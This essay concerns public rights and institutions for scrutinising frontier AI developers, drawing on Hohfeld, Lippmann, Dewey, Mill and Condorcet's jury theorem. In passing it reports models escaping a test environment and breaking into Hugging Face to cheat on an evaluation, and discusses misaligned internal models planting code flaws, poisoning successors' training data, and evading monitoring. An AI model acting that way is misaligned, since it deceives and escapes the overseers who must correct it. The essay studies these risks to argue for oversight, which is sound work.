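# Public rights and duties for scrutinising frontier AI development

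## What developers know that the public does not, and what a right to scrutinise is

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. There are only a few, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. California law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because these companies build the models and run them before anyone else does, they hold most of the information about what might go wrong. Scrutiny of frontier AI development means finding out what a developer does, judging it, and being able to make the developer answer for it. Citizens may attempt this themselves or rely on public bodies (regulators, legislatures, courts, inspectorates and government institutes) to act for them.

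The usual case for outside scrutiny of frontier AI development is that its effects are far-reaching. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that decisions about training and using large language models (LLMs) have consequences too wide for developers to make them alone, and that users, civil society and policymakers need trustworthy information to steer them. This is a reason to think scrutiny would be good, but it does not by itself give anyone a right to it.

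### What only the developers know

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on how much they tell the public, and found them especially closed about the data and computing power that go into training their models. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in the previous edition, though the drop may partly reflect changes to the indicators and the addition of companies. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, offers clearer evidence of a decline. In 2024 it disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations, and gave the energy use and carbon emissions as well. In 2025 it disclosed none of these.

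Developers publish many test results, but outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies described their methods in little detail and that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. The overlap matters because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that do privileged jobs inside the company: writing training code, generating training data and running safety evaluations. If such a model were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or had been tampered with, it could plant exploitable flaws in code or poison its successor's training data. To judge that danger, an outsider would want to know how long the model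 runs without a person steering it and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Developers have no standard procedure for reporting either.

This part of the gap may well grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Twenty people's expectations are weak evidence, but in November 2026 NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* relayed a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models well beyond anything the public could use.

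Incidents are only partly visible to the public. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* recounts OpenAI's admission that two of its models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, to cheat on an evaluation. A victim outside the company can notice a break-in, but the developer holds the record of what the models were supposed to be doing. An incident that stays inside the company may have no outside witness.

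Disagreement among staff is the hardest thing for the public to see. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In the November report, more than two dozen sources described arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to release the next models, or even to go on training new ones. Many outlets repeated this report, but it should be counted only once. *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), in the Hungarian financial daily Portfolio, pointed out that the report offered no comparable series of measurements from which a reader could tell whether the models had become harder to control, and that much of what it said about unreleased models came from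 anonymous sources. The companies replied that they had tightened their requirements or would hold models back to their own disadvantage, which outsiders also cannot check.

Some of this reaches investors. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* notes that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering. Listing a risk factor discloses a danger to investors but does not assess it. No federal rule required Anthropic to give the public an assessment either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (April 2026) says the US government "requires zero transparency". The public therefore has to rely on state and foreign law, and on what the companies choose to disclose.

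### Rights, duties and powers

The word "right" has several meanings, and a citizen's "right to know" may give them little, depending on which kind of right it is. The standard way to distinguish these kinds comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), whose scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* explains. He found four basic elements in what people call rights, each of which implies something about the other party.

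A claim is the most familiar kind of right. A person has a claim that someone else do something if, and only if, that someone owes them a duty to do it. An employee's right to her wages is a claim, and it corresponds to her employer's duty to pay them. So if a citizen has a claim to a document, somebody has a duty to supply it. If nobody can say who has that duty, the citizen has no claim, whatever a charter or a company's mission statement promises.

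A power is the ability to change what someone is bound or free to do. When a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, the midshipman acquires a duty to scrub it. A regulator's power to inspect works the same way. The developer is *liable*, in Hohfeld's term, to come under a duty to hand over files when the inspector asks for them, but it has no standing duty to hand over every file. A power to demand documents can therefore reach those that nobody thought of when drafting the law, which a claim to documents would not cover.

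A privilege is the absence of a duty. AI21's model was far below California's threshold, so if no other law required the company to publish the computing figure, it was free to do so in 2024 and free to stop. An immunity protects its holder from someone else's power, as when a university cannot fire a professor for publishing unpopular views.

| What the person scrutinising has | What the developer has | Example |
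|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | A citizen may read the risk summary, and the developer must post it |
| Power | Liability | An inspector orders the test logs, and the developer must now produce them |
| Privilege | No claim | An employee may speak, and the developer has no claim to her silence |
| Immunity | Disability | The developer cannot remove the employee's protection by contract |

A law said to give the public a right to information may require a developer to publish a document but let only a state official enforce that duty. Theories of rights disagree about whether a citizen then has a right to the document. The will theory holds that a right gives its holder control over another's duty, so she has no right, because she can neither enforce the duty nor waive it. On the interest theory, it can be enough that the duty exists to serve her interests. Whether we call this a right matters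 less than the fact that she has no way to make the developer publish if the official does not act.

A developer could also object that a lawyer owes her client an account of her work because she acts for the client, whereas a developer acts for its owners and was never hired by the public. But being called to account does not always depend on such a relationship. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, points out that courts and professional associations call people to account without having delegated anything to them. The public's standing would instead come from being affected by decisions it had no part in, which is roughly how the philosopher John Dewey defined a public.

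### One risk assessment, four recipients

Suppose a developer has a model that writes much of the code for training the next one, and its safety team has written an assessment of the risk that the model will plant flaws that reviewers miss. The assessment describes the monitoring, gives the results of attempts to get past it, and notes that two members of the team think the conclusion is too optimistic. Who should receive this assessment?

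If everyone should be able to see the information, the law needs a publication duty, meaning a duty to make information available to all. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) think policy should often favour publication, because governments have limited resources and journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. But publishing the full text would show competitors how the company works. Charnock and colleagues also worry that details of the safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them. They would give the public a high-level or redacted summary that covers, for example, the kinds of task the model does and the kinds of safeguard around it. Such a summary would probably leave out my two dissenters.

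Under a reporting duty, developers give the information to a public body, which may keep it confidential. The regulator could then read the whole assessment, including any dissent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes companies' worry that secrets given to a government can still get out through a security breach or a freedom-of-information law. Citizens, for their part, must trust the regulator to have read the assessment properly. The value of a reporting duty also depends on its wording. California and the European Union both already ask developers for some information about internal use, but Charnock and colleagues observe that neither specifies what developers should disclose.

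An appointed auditor can test a developer's systems, which someone who only reads its documents cannot do. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic consented to this, and a company can withdraw its consent. An auditor appointed by law would have a claim to the company's files. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know whether a developer pays any outside tester and whether it restricts what the tester may disclose.

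The employee who wants to disclose the assessment already has it. She needs a privilege to speak, since her contract may forbid it, and protection from retaliation if she does. In 2024 several OpenAI employees signed an open letter on these matters anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). Existing protections for whistleblowers, people who disclose wrongdoing or danger inside their own organisation, mostly concern breaches of the law, and a company that ignores its own safety policy may not break any law. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, alleged something of this kind in 2024 when they wrote that the company had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of internal safety procedures, according to Portfolio.

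### Knowing, judging and making answer

Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to the account, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about whether the consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from giving out information voluntarily. He also counts informal consequences, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

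Scrutiny of frontier AI can be divided into knowing what developers are doing, judging it, and making them answer for it. Few people can do all three. Insiders know the most but are the least free to share what they know. Outside experts can judge a test if they are given access to it. Public bodies can compel developers to answer and can punish them, but may lack the technical staff to know what to ask for. Citizens can vote, complain and protest.

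The November story shows judgement without knowledge, because politicians took positions on it within a day although outsiders could not examine its evidence. Given that lack of access, Representative Greg Casar responded sensibly when he said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". A test score with no method attached is an example of knowledge without judgement, and so is a document that a company posts for no particular audience. Bovens denies that transparency alone amounts to accountability because no specific forum has to examine what the company publishes.

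The transparency index is an example of knowing and judging with little power to impose consequences. Its team collects the facts, scores the companies and publishes the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big developers try to avoid an especially low place but have little reason to aim for a high one, so embarrassment has only a small effect. Critics call disclosure that changes nothing "transparency washing", and Bommasani and colleagues take this criticism seriously, recommending a concrete plan for how officials will use what companies disclose. Sanctions without knowledge would be no better, because a regulator that can fine a company but cannot inspect it will punish whatever happens to leak, which gives developers a reason to write less down.

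### The evidence dilemma

All this assumes that somebody knows what to ask for, which is doubtful in a field that changes every few months. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that respond too early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. The phrase comes from an earlier international scientific report on AI safety, which Bommasani and colleagues quote. That report warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, and the Carnegie report adds that they might also be hard to remove.

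The Carnegie group's way out is to make rules that produce evidence. California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check. This seems to me the best available answer,

 but it does not dissolve the dilemma. A disclosure law is itself an early rule, and the report concedes that California's first choices, such as how much detail to require, will shape its handling of AI risk for years.

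The evidence also comes from the companies. Bommasani and colleagues recall that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. They do not attribute the same motives to AI developers, and the case for scrutiny does not require it, because a company can know one thing and say another, and outsiders without access cannot tell when this is happening. Independent experts are also scarce. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

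Philosophical argument can show why the public might be entitled to scrutinise AI developers and what it would need in order to do so well, and legal texts set out what developers must do. Finding out whether these duties change what companies do, and what happens to people who rely on the duties, requires evidence from company documents, other industries, the experience of dissenters and outside researchers, and the incidents of 2026.

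## Lippmann and Dewey on whether the public can judge experts

A right to scrutinise AI developers would do little for people who could not judge what they found. In the 1920s, two Americans, the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey, argued about whether ordinary citizens can judge matters that only specialists understand. Their examples were railways, tariffs and a nitrogen plant, but frontier AI presents the same difficulty, because a few people make decisions with large effects and most of the people affected cannot follow the details.

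### Lippmann's case against the competent citizen

*The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, the opening chapter of Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922), describes an island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. The island had no telegraph cable, and the British mail steamer came once every sixty days. When it arrived in mid-September, the captain told the islanders that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks. Until then they had treated one another as neighbours, which was reasonable given their out-of-date information. Lippmann thought that citizens of large modern societies are usually in this position.

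In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) argued that democratic theory expects a citizen to know what is going on and to have an opinion worth hearing on every public question. He called this imaginary citizen "omnicompetent" and said he had never met one, even among presidents and professors of political science. He could not meet the standard himself, although he followed public affairs for a living.

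Lippmann cited low voter turnout as evidence that the public is unable to judge. Between 1896 and 1920, the number of Americans entitled to vote trebled and reformers gave them more to vote on, yet turnout in presidential elections fell from about 81 to 52 per cent. In the 1923 Chicago mayoral election, 723,000 of 1.4 million eligible people voted. About a quarter of the people researchers interviewed afterwards admitted that they were not interested. This is weaker evidence than Lippmann suggested, because people who are able to judge may still stay at home when they see nothing worth choosing between.

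Lippmann's replies to the usual remedies are better. Reformers said that schools should prepare citizens, so he read a civics textbook and found that its eleven pages on the city described twelve problems. The book did not explain how anyone with a job and children could keep up with them. He also argued that a problem changes by the time teachers have understood it, an objection that has more force for AI than it had for city sewers. He answered those who hoped for better morals with a story about an absent-minded professor who walks into a tree at twilight, takes it for a man, and apologises for having thought it was a tree. The professor's perfect manners do not prevent his factual mistake. More frequent voting would not help either, because people who lack the time to study one question would not study several.

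These replies rest on a distinction between people who carry out an action and people who watch it from outside. Someone building a house makes a hundred connected decisions and lives with the results, while a voter marks a ballot that counts the same whether she thought about it for a year or a minute. For Lippmann, members of the public are always outsiders to what government does. They can approve or reject what officials have done or propose to do, but they cannot design or run it, so their useful role is to back the people who govern or replace them. He regarded elections as a substitute for civil war, with each side counting its supporters instead of fighting. He thought the public's interest was in having rules that people kept and a fair way of changing them, and that it could leave the content of the rules to those involved.

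Lippmann still called the need for continuous publicity indisputable, and he wanted large fact-finding agencies. But he denied that the purpose of publishing was to inform every voter. Only a few executives, bankers, regulators and representatives of firms that shipped goods read the railways' published accounts, but that was enough to make the accounts useful. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's safety documents are worth publishing even if hardly any citizens read them, provided that some trained people with a reason to care do.

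The weakness is that the specialists who read the accounts have their own interests. A banker reads a railway's accounts to see whether it can repay a loan, and a shipper reads them to see whether the freight rates are fair. But someone who lives beside the line and worries about the boilers has no specialist reading for her unless somebody appoints one.

### Dewey's reply

Dewey (1927), in *The Public and Its Problems*, acknowledged a large debt to Lippmann and agreed that the omnicompetent citizen was an illusion, but disagreed about what followed from this. He thought that individuals had never produced knowledge alone, because they depend on tools, methods and information that people pass to one another. Citizens' ignorance might therefore reflect how well their society collects and shares information.

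Dewey began by asking what a public is. A conversation that affects only the two people having it is private, but if they are merchants planning to monopolise a market, it affects many others and becomes a public matter. He also gave the example of blood feuds. An injury was once the business of the injured man and his attacker, but friends and relatives joined in, and the quarrel could last for generations. The people drawn in had a common interest in stopping it, and they set up procedures to do so. A public, then, is everyone so seriously affected by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings that somebody needs to manage those consequences systematically. Officials are the people who do this.

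This definition applies whether or not the people causing the effects hold public office. Dewey named business corporations, churches and trade unions as groups whose conduct can create a public. He also thought such groups could not supervise the effects themselves, because the effects fall on people outside the group. If he was right, a developer's internal safety board cannot replace outside oversight, however conscientious its members are.

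The next difficulty is that a public may not know that it exists. During the First World War, politicians urged American farmers to grow more food. Prices rose and the farmers borrowed. Then the war ended, impoverished countries stopped buying, and the farmers were left with their mortgages. Decisions made all over the world had harmed them, and people who cannot trace a harm to its source cannot organise against it. The same could happen to job applicants who never learn that an AI system ranked them low.

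Even when people know what concerns them, the questions may be too technical for them to judge. Dewey's example was Muscle Shoals, where the government had built a plant to make nitrogen for explosives and fertiliser. Deciding what to do with it after the war required chemistry, agriculture, engineering and finance, and while the legislators hesitated, inventors found cheaper ways of making nitrates. Dewey's argument here is close to Lippmann's. Dewey also said that new technology creates new publics faster than it creates institutions for them, and that the old institutions get in the way.

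Dewey gave several reasons not to let experts decide. The first was that if the masses were as ignorant and unruly as their critics claimed, they would not submit quietly to experts either, but this shows only that expert rule would be unstable. His second, more serious reason was that experts are good at technical tasks once someone has settled what the task is for. An engineer who knows how to build a nitrogen plant does not know from that whether farmers or the army should have the nitrogen. The third was that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. Dewey compared them to a shoemaker, who knows best how to mend a shoe but must learn from the wearer where it pinches.

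Dewey therefore wanted experts to discover facts and make them known, but not to frame policy on their own authority. Citizens would not need the skill to carry out the investigations, only the ability to judge what the results meant for their common concerns. Dewey said nobody knew whether they could do this, because they had never had the information. He gave an example that makes his hope plausible but does not prove it. An ordinary mechanic of his day could talk about ohms and amperes, which Isaac Newton could not have done. The mechanic was no cleverer than Newton, but he lived among better tools and ideas.

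### What the division of labour needs

Several requirements follow from this arrangement, and they are more demanding than a general wish for openness.

Dewey argued that inquiry must be free, and he thought it absurd to believe that governments had made it so merely by repealing old restrictions, since people also need the methods and means to investigate. For example, no law stops a university researcher from studying how a frontier model behaves inside the company that built it, but she cannot do so without access to the model or the records.

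Researchers then have to publish what they find. Dewey quoted an old friend with little schooling who said that some things would be "not only found out" but "known". The public cannot learn from an unpublished finding, and others cannot test it. Publication must also be timely and continuous. Dewey compared public opinion that forms only in a crisis to a doctor who suppresses the symptoms in an emergency and never treats the disease. A risk assessment that appears a year after a model came into use would be of little use to the public in judging whether and how the model should be used.

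Affected people must also have a way to inform the experts, and Dewey insisted that it should *force* the experts to take notice. A feedback form that the company can ignore does not meet this standard, but a right to complain to a regulator that must reply comes closer.

Dewey wanted governments to treat policies as working hypotheses, observe their effects and revise them accordingly. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has built her defence of democracy on this idea. On Dewey's view, a law on AI would need to include a way of finding out whether it works.

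Dewey claimed only that such conditions were necessary, and he declined to say how they might come about. This leaves open Lippmann's question about who will read all this material. Dewey answered that good writing could interest a mass audience in the results of inquiry, and that material would restrain people a little just by being available, even if it went unread. The second point is close to what Lippmann had said about the railways.

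Lippmann and Dewey were therefore closer than the usual picture of technocrat against democrat suggests. Both wanted experts to gather facts and publish them. Lippmann thought the facts would mainly serve insiders and the people who deal with them, while citizens would judge the outcome. Dewey thought insiders would collect the wrong facts unless citizens could tell them what to look for.

### Facts that few can interpret, and facts unsafe to publish

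Dewey's division works best when experts can hand over a fact whose meaning is reasonably clear. A chemist reports that the river contains lead, and the town decides whether to pay for a filter. Many facts about frontier AI are harder to interpret. Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring caught 97 of 100 flaws that testers had deliberately planted in computer code. This sounds reassuring to a citizen, but a specialist would ask whether the planted flaws resembled those a capable model might write if it were trying to avoid notice. If they were much cruder, the result is very weak evidence that the monitoring would catch such a model. The testers largely determined what the result could show when they chose which flaws to plant, so a citizen who receives only the result cannot judge how it bears on her concerns.

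Dewey should have anticipated this problem, since his book opens by denying that the meaning of facts is self-evident. A narrower version of his view can still be defended, in which citizens may be able to use a disagreement among experts even when they cannot resolve it. If one evaluator thinks the 97 is good evidence of safety and another thinks it worthless, the reader learns that the matter is unsettled. She is as entitled as the evaluators to an opinion on how much unsettled danger to accept in return for a useful product, because that is not a technical question. But a company can hire experts to disagree, so a published dispute may reflect real doubt or a large budget, and telling which also takes some expertise.

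The comparison with the shoe also fails for some of the most important risks. It fits harms that people already feel, such as an unfair refusal of credit, but nobody has yet felt a catastrophe caused by a future model, so nobody can report where it hurts. The advice to revise policies in light of their results has a similar problem, because some results might leave no chance to revise them. Tests, near misses and small incidents would have to substitute for the experience that Dewey relied on. Since these are the only warnings available, the case for reporting them is stronger, but the public also becomes more dependent on the people who interpret them.

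Some information would be dangerous to publish, most obviously instructions by which a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but also the details of safeguards. Dewey's book offers little help here. He wrote that a public cannot exist without "full publicity" about all the consequences that concern it, and he listed secrecy, along with bias and propaganda, among the things that inquiry should replace.

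However, he asked for publicity about *consequences*, which leaves room to withhold dangerous details. A model giving dangerous help to untrained people is a consequence that concerns everyone. The instructions it gives are not, and a citizen does not need to read them to decide whether she wants such a model released. A developer could therefore publish what kind of danger its testers found, how serious they thought it was, what they could not test and whether any of them dissented, while withholding the method.

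When a developer decides what to withhold, outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding details for the honest reason that they are dangerous or the commercial reason that they are embarrassing. Inspectors with no stake in the company therefore have to see the whole file and say whether the public summary is fair. The public would have to trust these inspectors as it now trusts the developer, but it could choose, pay and dismiss them through its representatives. For secret material, Lippmann's account is closer to the truth than Dewey's, because citizens cannot judge the facts and have to judge the people and the procedure instead.

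### Whether private developers owe the public this

Dewey's definition makes the conduct of AI developers a matter of public concern, but that alone does not mean they owe the public anything. A baker who opens a shop opposite another baker does not have to show him her recipes or accounts, even if the competition ruins him. If every effect on other people created a right to information, no business could keep anything private. Dewey's threshold was that the consequences be extensive, lasting and serious enough to need systematic oversight. He left the affected people and their officials to decide when a case meets that threshold, and he warned that they could get this wrong.

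In Hohfeld's terms, being affected gives the public a good reason to use its *power* to create duties through law, but it is a weaker basis for saying that each citizen already has a *claim* on the developer before any law exists. The one exception is probably a duty to warn. The owners of a chemical plant who know that a tank may burst ought to warn the neighbours even if no law requires it, and a developer that knows of a comparable danger seems to have the same duty. But this duty covers only serious dangers that the developer knows about, so it gives the public much less than a general right to inspect the developer's work.

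Some writers want much more than information. In *AGI and Democracy* (dated 2023 but evidently written in early 2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal ask whether democracies should allow companies to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. By AGI they mean a computational system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They argue that AGI would reshape the economy, politics and culture, and that in a democracy the people should decide together on changes of that size. They call it "self-evidently undemocratic" that a few people in a few companies are now deciding instead. They think rules about how to build AGI safely are not enough, because the public should first decide whether it wants AGI built.

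This is less evident than Lazar and Pascal suggest. Nobody voted on whether to develop the printing press or the internet. Democracies normally let people do what the law does not forbid, and legislate when problems appear. Lazar and Pascal mention human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back, but companies never committed tens of billions of dollars to cloning.

They have a better argument later in the essay. Suppose AGI works as intended and is good at the tasks of government. Officials will have strong reasons to let it carry out rules, then write them, and eventually set priorities. People could remain formally in charge while losing the habit and ability of making decisions. Long experience with automation shows that humans are poor at supervising a system that is usually right. The normal practice of acting first and legislating later assumes that a democracy will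 still be able to correct its mistakes. If AGI might damage that ability, there is a reason to decide beforehand that did not apply to the printing press. The strength of that reason depends on how likely such damage is, which they do not estimate.

Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that asks the public for its views still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers, and they expect it to favour investors when their interests conflict with the public's views. This holds whether or not one accepts that AGI needs prior permission. Either way, a public that wanted to give or refuse permission would first need to know what the developers know, a point Lazar and Pascal do not develop.

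Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, go further in another direction. They borrow from the French theorist Henri Lefebvre, who held that residents should shape their city and not leave it to planners and property markets. People should have the same sort of right over AI, which these researchers regard as infrastructure. They describe it as a power to guide how AI develops, and distinguish it from narrower rights to an explanation or to redress. They give four arguments:

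- **Democratic legitimacy.** People should have a say in decisions that affect them, and AI now influences loans, university admissions and the political material people see.
- **Social justice.** Models learn from large bodies of data that may leave out minority values, so the people left out should help to govern them.
- **Epistemic autonomy.** A few companies whose systems filter information could narrow what people believe, and communities should control the conditions under which they form their views.
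- **The production of data.** Society as a whole produced the data on which the models depend, so society should have a share in managing it.

These arguments do not all support scrutiny of frontier developers equally well. The legitimacy argument is the argument from being affected, with the strengths and limits already described. The social justice argument supports consulting many kinds of people about how a model should behave, but it gives no particular reason to show them the results of a security test. The argument from epistemic autonomy does support disclosure, since people cannot guard against an influence they cannot examine. The argument from data is the most distinctive, because it rests on something the public contributed and would apply even to a harmless model. Yet people who contributed writing to the internet seem to have a better case for payment, or for a say in how companies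 use their writing, than for access to a risk assessment.

Mushkani and colleagues arrange public involvement on a ladder of four steps. On the lowest, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. On the second, companies take some advice; on the third, governments set rules; and at the top, citizens control AI through assemblies and jointly owned data. In one of the nine case studies supporting the proposal, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped to design an algorithm for allocating donations. When researchers ran it on past data, it sent more than human staff had to poorer areas with less access to food. The project succeeded, but its participants knew the work at first hand and could understand what the algorithm was for. None of the nine cases let citizens decide whether a company should train or release a frontier model, and neither does public red-teaming, in which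 volunteers hunt for a model's faults. Mushkani and colleagues accept that in medicine and aviation communities might set the aims while specialists control the technical details, which is similar to Dewey's division.

They also concede that communities may lack the resources to take part and that it is unclear who would pay. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich includes such costs in a general case against wider participation. He argues that the call for participation rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real need for legitimation. He also argues that participation duplicates existing forms of governance, leads to injustice by consuming resources, and is morally short-sighted, since participants will overlook things and create new problems. Finally, he considers it the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the call.

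The objection about resources is Lippmann's argument with a concern for fairness added. Meetings take time, and people with two jobs have less of it than retired professionals, so most participants in a process open to everyone may be people who already have influence. This is a strong objection to the top of the ladder, but it barely applies to a duty to publish, because citizens need not read what is published. The objection about duplication is weaker for frontier developers than for a bank that uses AI to assess loans. Regulators already supervise the bank, whereas companies training new models have had much less supervision, at least in the United States.

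Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions, and does not conclude that companies should be left alone. For AI developers, this would mean regulators who answer to elected representatives and have the staff and powers to inspect the companies. Lippmann could accept this arrangement, and Dewey would ask only that people outside it could make the regulators consider their concerns.

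Part of the quarrel comes from the word "democratise". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI* (2023), found that people use it for four aims: letting more people use AI, letting more people help to develop it, spreading the profits, and giving more people influence over decisions about it. These aims can conflict. A company that lets anyone download and modify its model widens use and development, but may do so against the wishes of a public worried about misuse. Seger and colleagues therefore give special importance to the governance of AI as the way to settle such conflicts.

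Their distinction shows that some proposals have little to do with scrutiny. Offering a free chatbot democratises its use but doesn't tell the public more about how the company tests it. Lazar and Pascal's "public option", a well-funded effort to develop AI in the public interest alongside private companies, would democratise development. It might give the state more staff who understand frontier models, which would help an inspectorate, but it would not open private companies' files to inspection. Joint ownership of data mainly concerns development and profits. Scrutiny belongs to governance, and people can support it while disagreeing about whether to democratise use, development or profits.

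Even a well-governed country's political system leaves out many of the people its companies affect. Dewey saw this in the First World War, when the decisions of a comparatively small number of people had consequences across the globe and no political organisation covered everyone who suffered them. A developer in San Francisco affects people in Nairobi and Dhaka who have no vote in California. If the developer has to report only to a Californian office, which may keep the report confidential, those people learn nothing from it. If the developer has to publish the report, they can read the same document as a Californian. Their own governments could demand more as a condition of market access, but few have a market that a developer would mind losing.

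## Why criticism and dissent make collective judgement more reliable

Dewey's division of labour works only if experts get the facts right or somebody notices when they do not. Critics help to catch these mistakes, which may benefit even the people they criticise. If so, a developer that sincerely wants its models to be safe has its own reasons to tolerate critics.

### Peirce and Mill on the freedom to contradict

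The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in about 1899 that people who want to learn must not be satisfied with what they are already inclined to think. He drew from this the rule "Do not block the way of inquiry," which allowed people to try any theory as long as they held it in a way that let investigation continue. People break the rule when they claim absolute certainty, or when they declare that nobody will ever know something, as the French philosopher Auguste Comte did about the chemical composition of the stars shortly before the spectroscope made it possible to find out. They also break it when they call a fact inexplicable or a law final.

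Peirce justified the rule by arguing that whenever we reason about facts, we judge a whole collection from a sample, which may be quite unlike the rest. Safety testers do this when they try a model on some thousands of prompts and infer how it will behave on billions. On Peirce's view, a developer may act on that inference but should not stop others from showing that the sample was unrepresentative. He also observed that men used to being obeyed in business readily admit that all opinions are fallible, but "always make exception of their own".

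He was writing mainly about habits of thought, so applying his rule to a company's confidentiality agreements extends it. Because he also told investigators to consider the economics of research, the rule does not oblige anyone to pay for every possible inquiry.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives four reasons against silencing an opinion. First, the opinion may be true. Second, even if it is mistaken, it will often contain part of the truth. Third, even if the accepted view is wholly true, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice. Fourth, they will eventually forget what it means and remember only the words. In the same way, staff could still recite a safety framework but no longer know which test result would stop a release.

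Mill argued that people are entitled to act on a belief only if others are free to contradict it, because their reason for treating it as true is that every attempt to refute it has failed. He was answering the objection that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on judgements that may be wrong, so they might as well suppress opinions they believe to be harmful. Suppression, he replied, assumes that a belief is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. If a developer decides that a model is safe enough to release, and its contracts forbid staff who disagree to speak, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision has withstood criticism.

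Mill also thought people should hear objections from those who believe them, not just from a teacher's summary. By this standard, a company board that hears from its safety team directly is better placed than one that reads the managers' account of the team's objections. Mill admired the Catholic Church's practice of appointing a devil's advocate before making anyone a saint, but recommended imaginary opponents only where real ones were lacking.

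Mill argued that even if only trained people need to hear and answer every objection, somebody must still be free to state it, and to say so if the answer is inadequate. The Church, he noted, let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to refute them but kept the books from the laity. Under a confidential reporting duty, the regulator is in the position of the clergy and the public in that of the laity. Mill rejected the Church's arrangement partly because each person was responsible for choosing a religion, and partly because the laity would get hold of the books anyway. These are poor reasons for publishing a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and Mill was defending opinions rather than methods. But he also argued that whether an opinion is harmful is itself open to dispute. That argument does apply to methods, and it is another reason for independent inspectors to check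 what a developer withholds as dangerous.

The greater limitation of Mill's argument is that it does not establish a claim, in Hohfeld's sense, to the information critics need. It supports only a privilege to criticise and a claim against being silenced. Mill also admitted that debate often makes the participants more stubborn, but he expected it to benefit calmer bystanders. A critic who never persuades an AI company may therefore still be useful to everyone else.

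### Condorcet's theorem and the single source

Mill gives reasons to expect criticism to help, but no way to estimate how much. Elizabeth Anderson's *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) compares three models of how a group reaches good judgements by how well each accounts for the diversity of citizens, the interaction of voting with discussion, and feedback such as elections and protests.

The oldest model comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who in 1785 considered a group choosing between two answers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, he assumed that the group decides by majority and that its members are competent and independent. In the simplest version, competence means that each member is right with a probability above one half. Independence means that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. If an odd number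 *n* of people vote, and each is right with probability *p*, the probability that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those voters form a majority.

If eleven people vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure rises to about 98 per cent. But majority voting makes a group less reliable than its members when they are usually wrong. If each of the eleven is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time.

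The result also depends heavily on independence. Suppose some of the eleven simply adopt the view of one source that is right 60 per cent of the time, while the others continue to judge for themselves with the same accuracy. The formula can be adapted to give these probabilities:

| Voters who follow the same source | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Three | 0.70 |
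| Five | 0.62 |
| Six or more | 0.60 |

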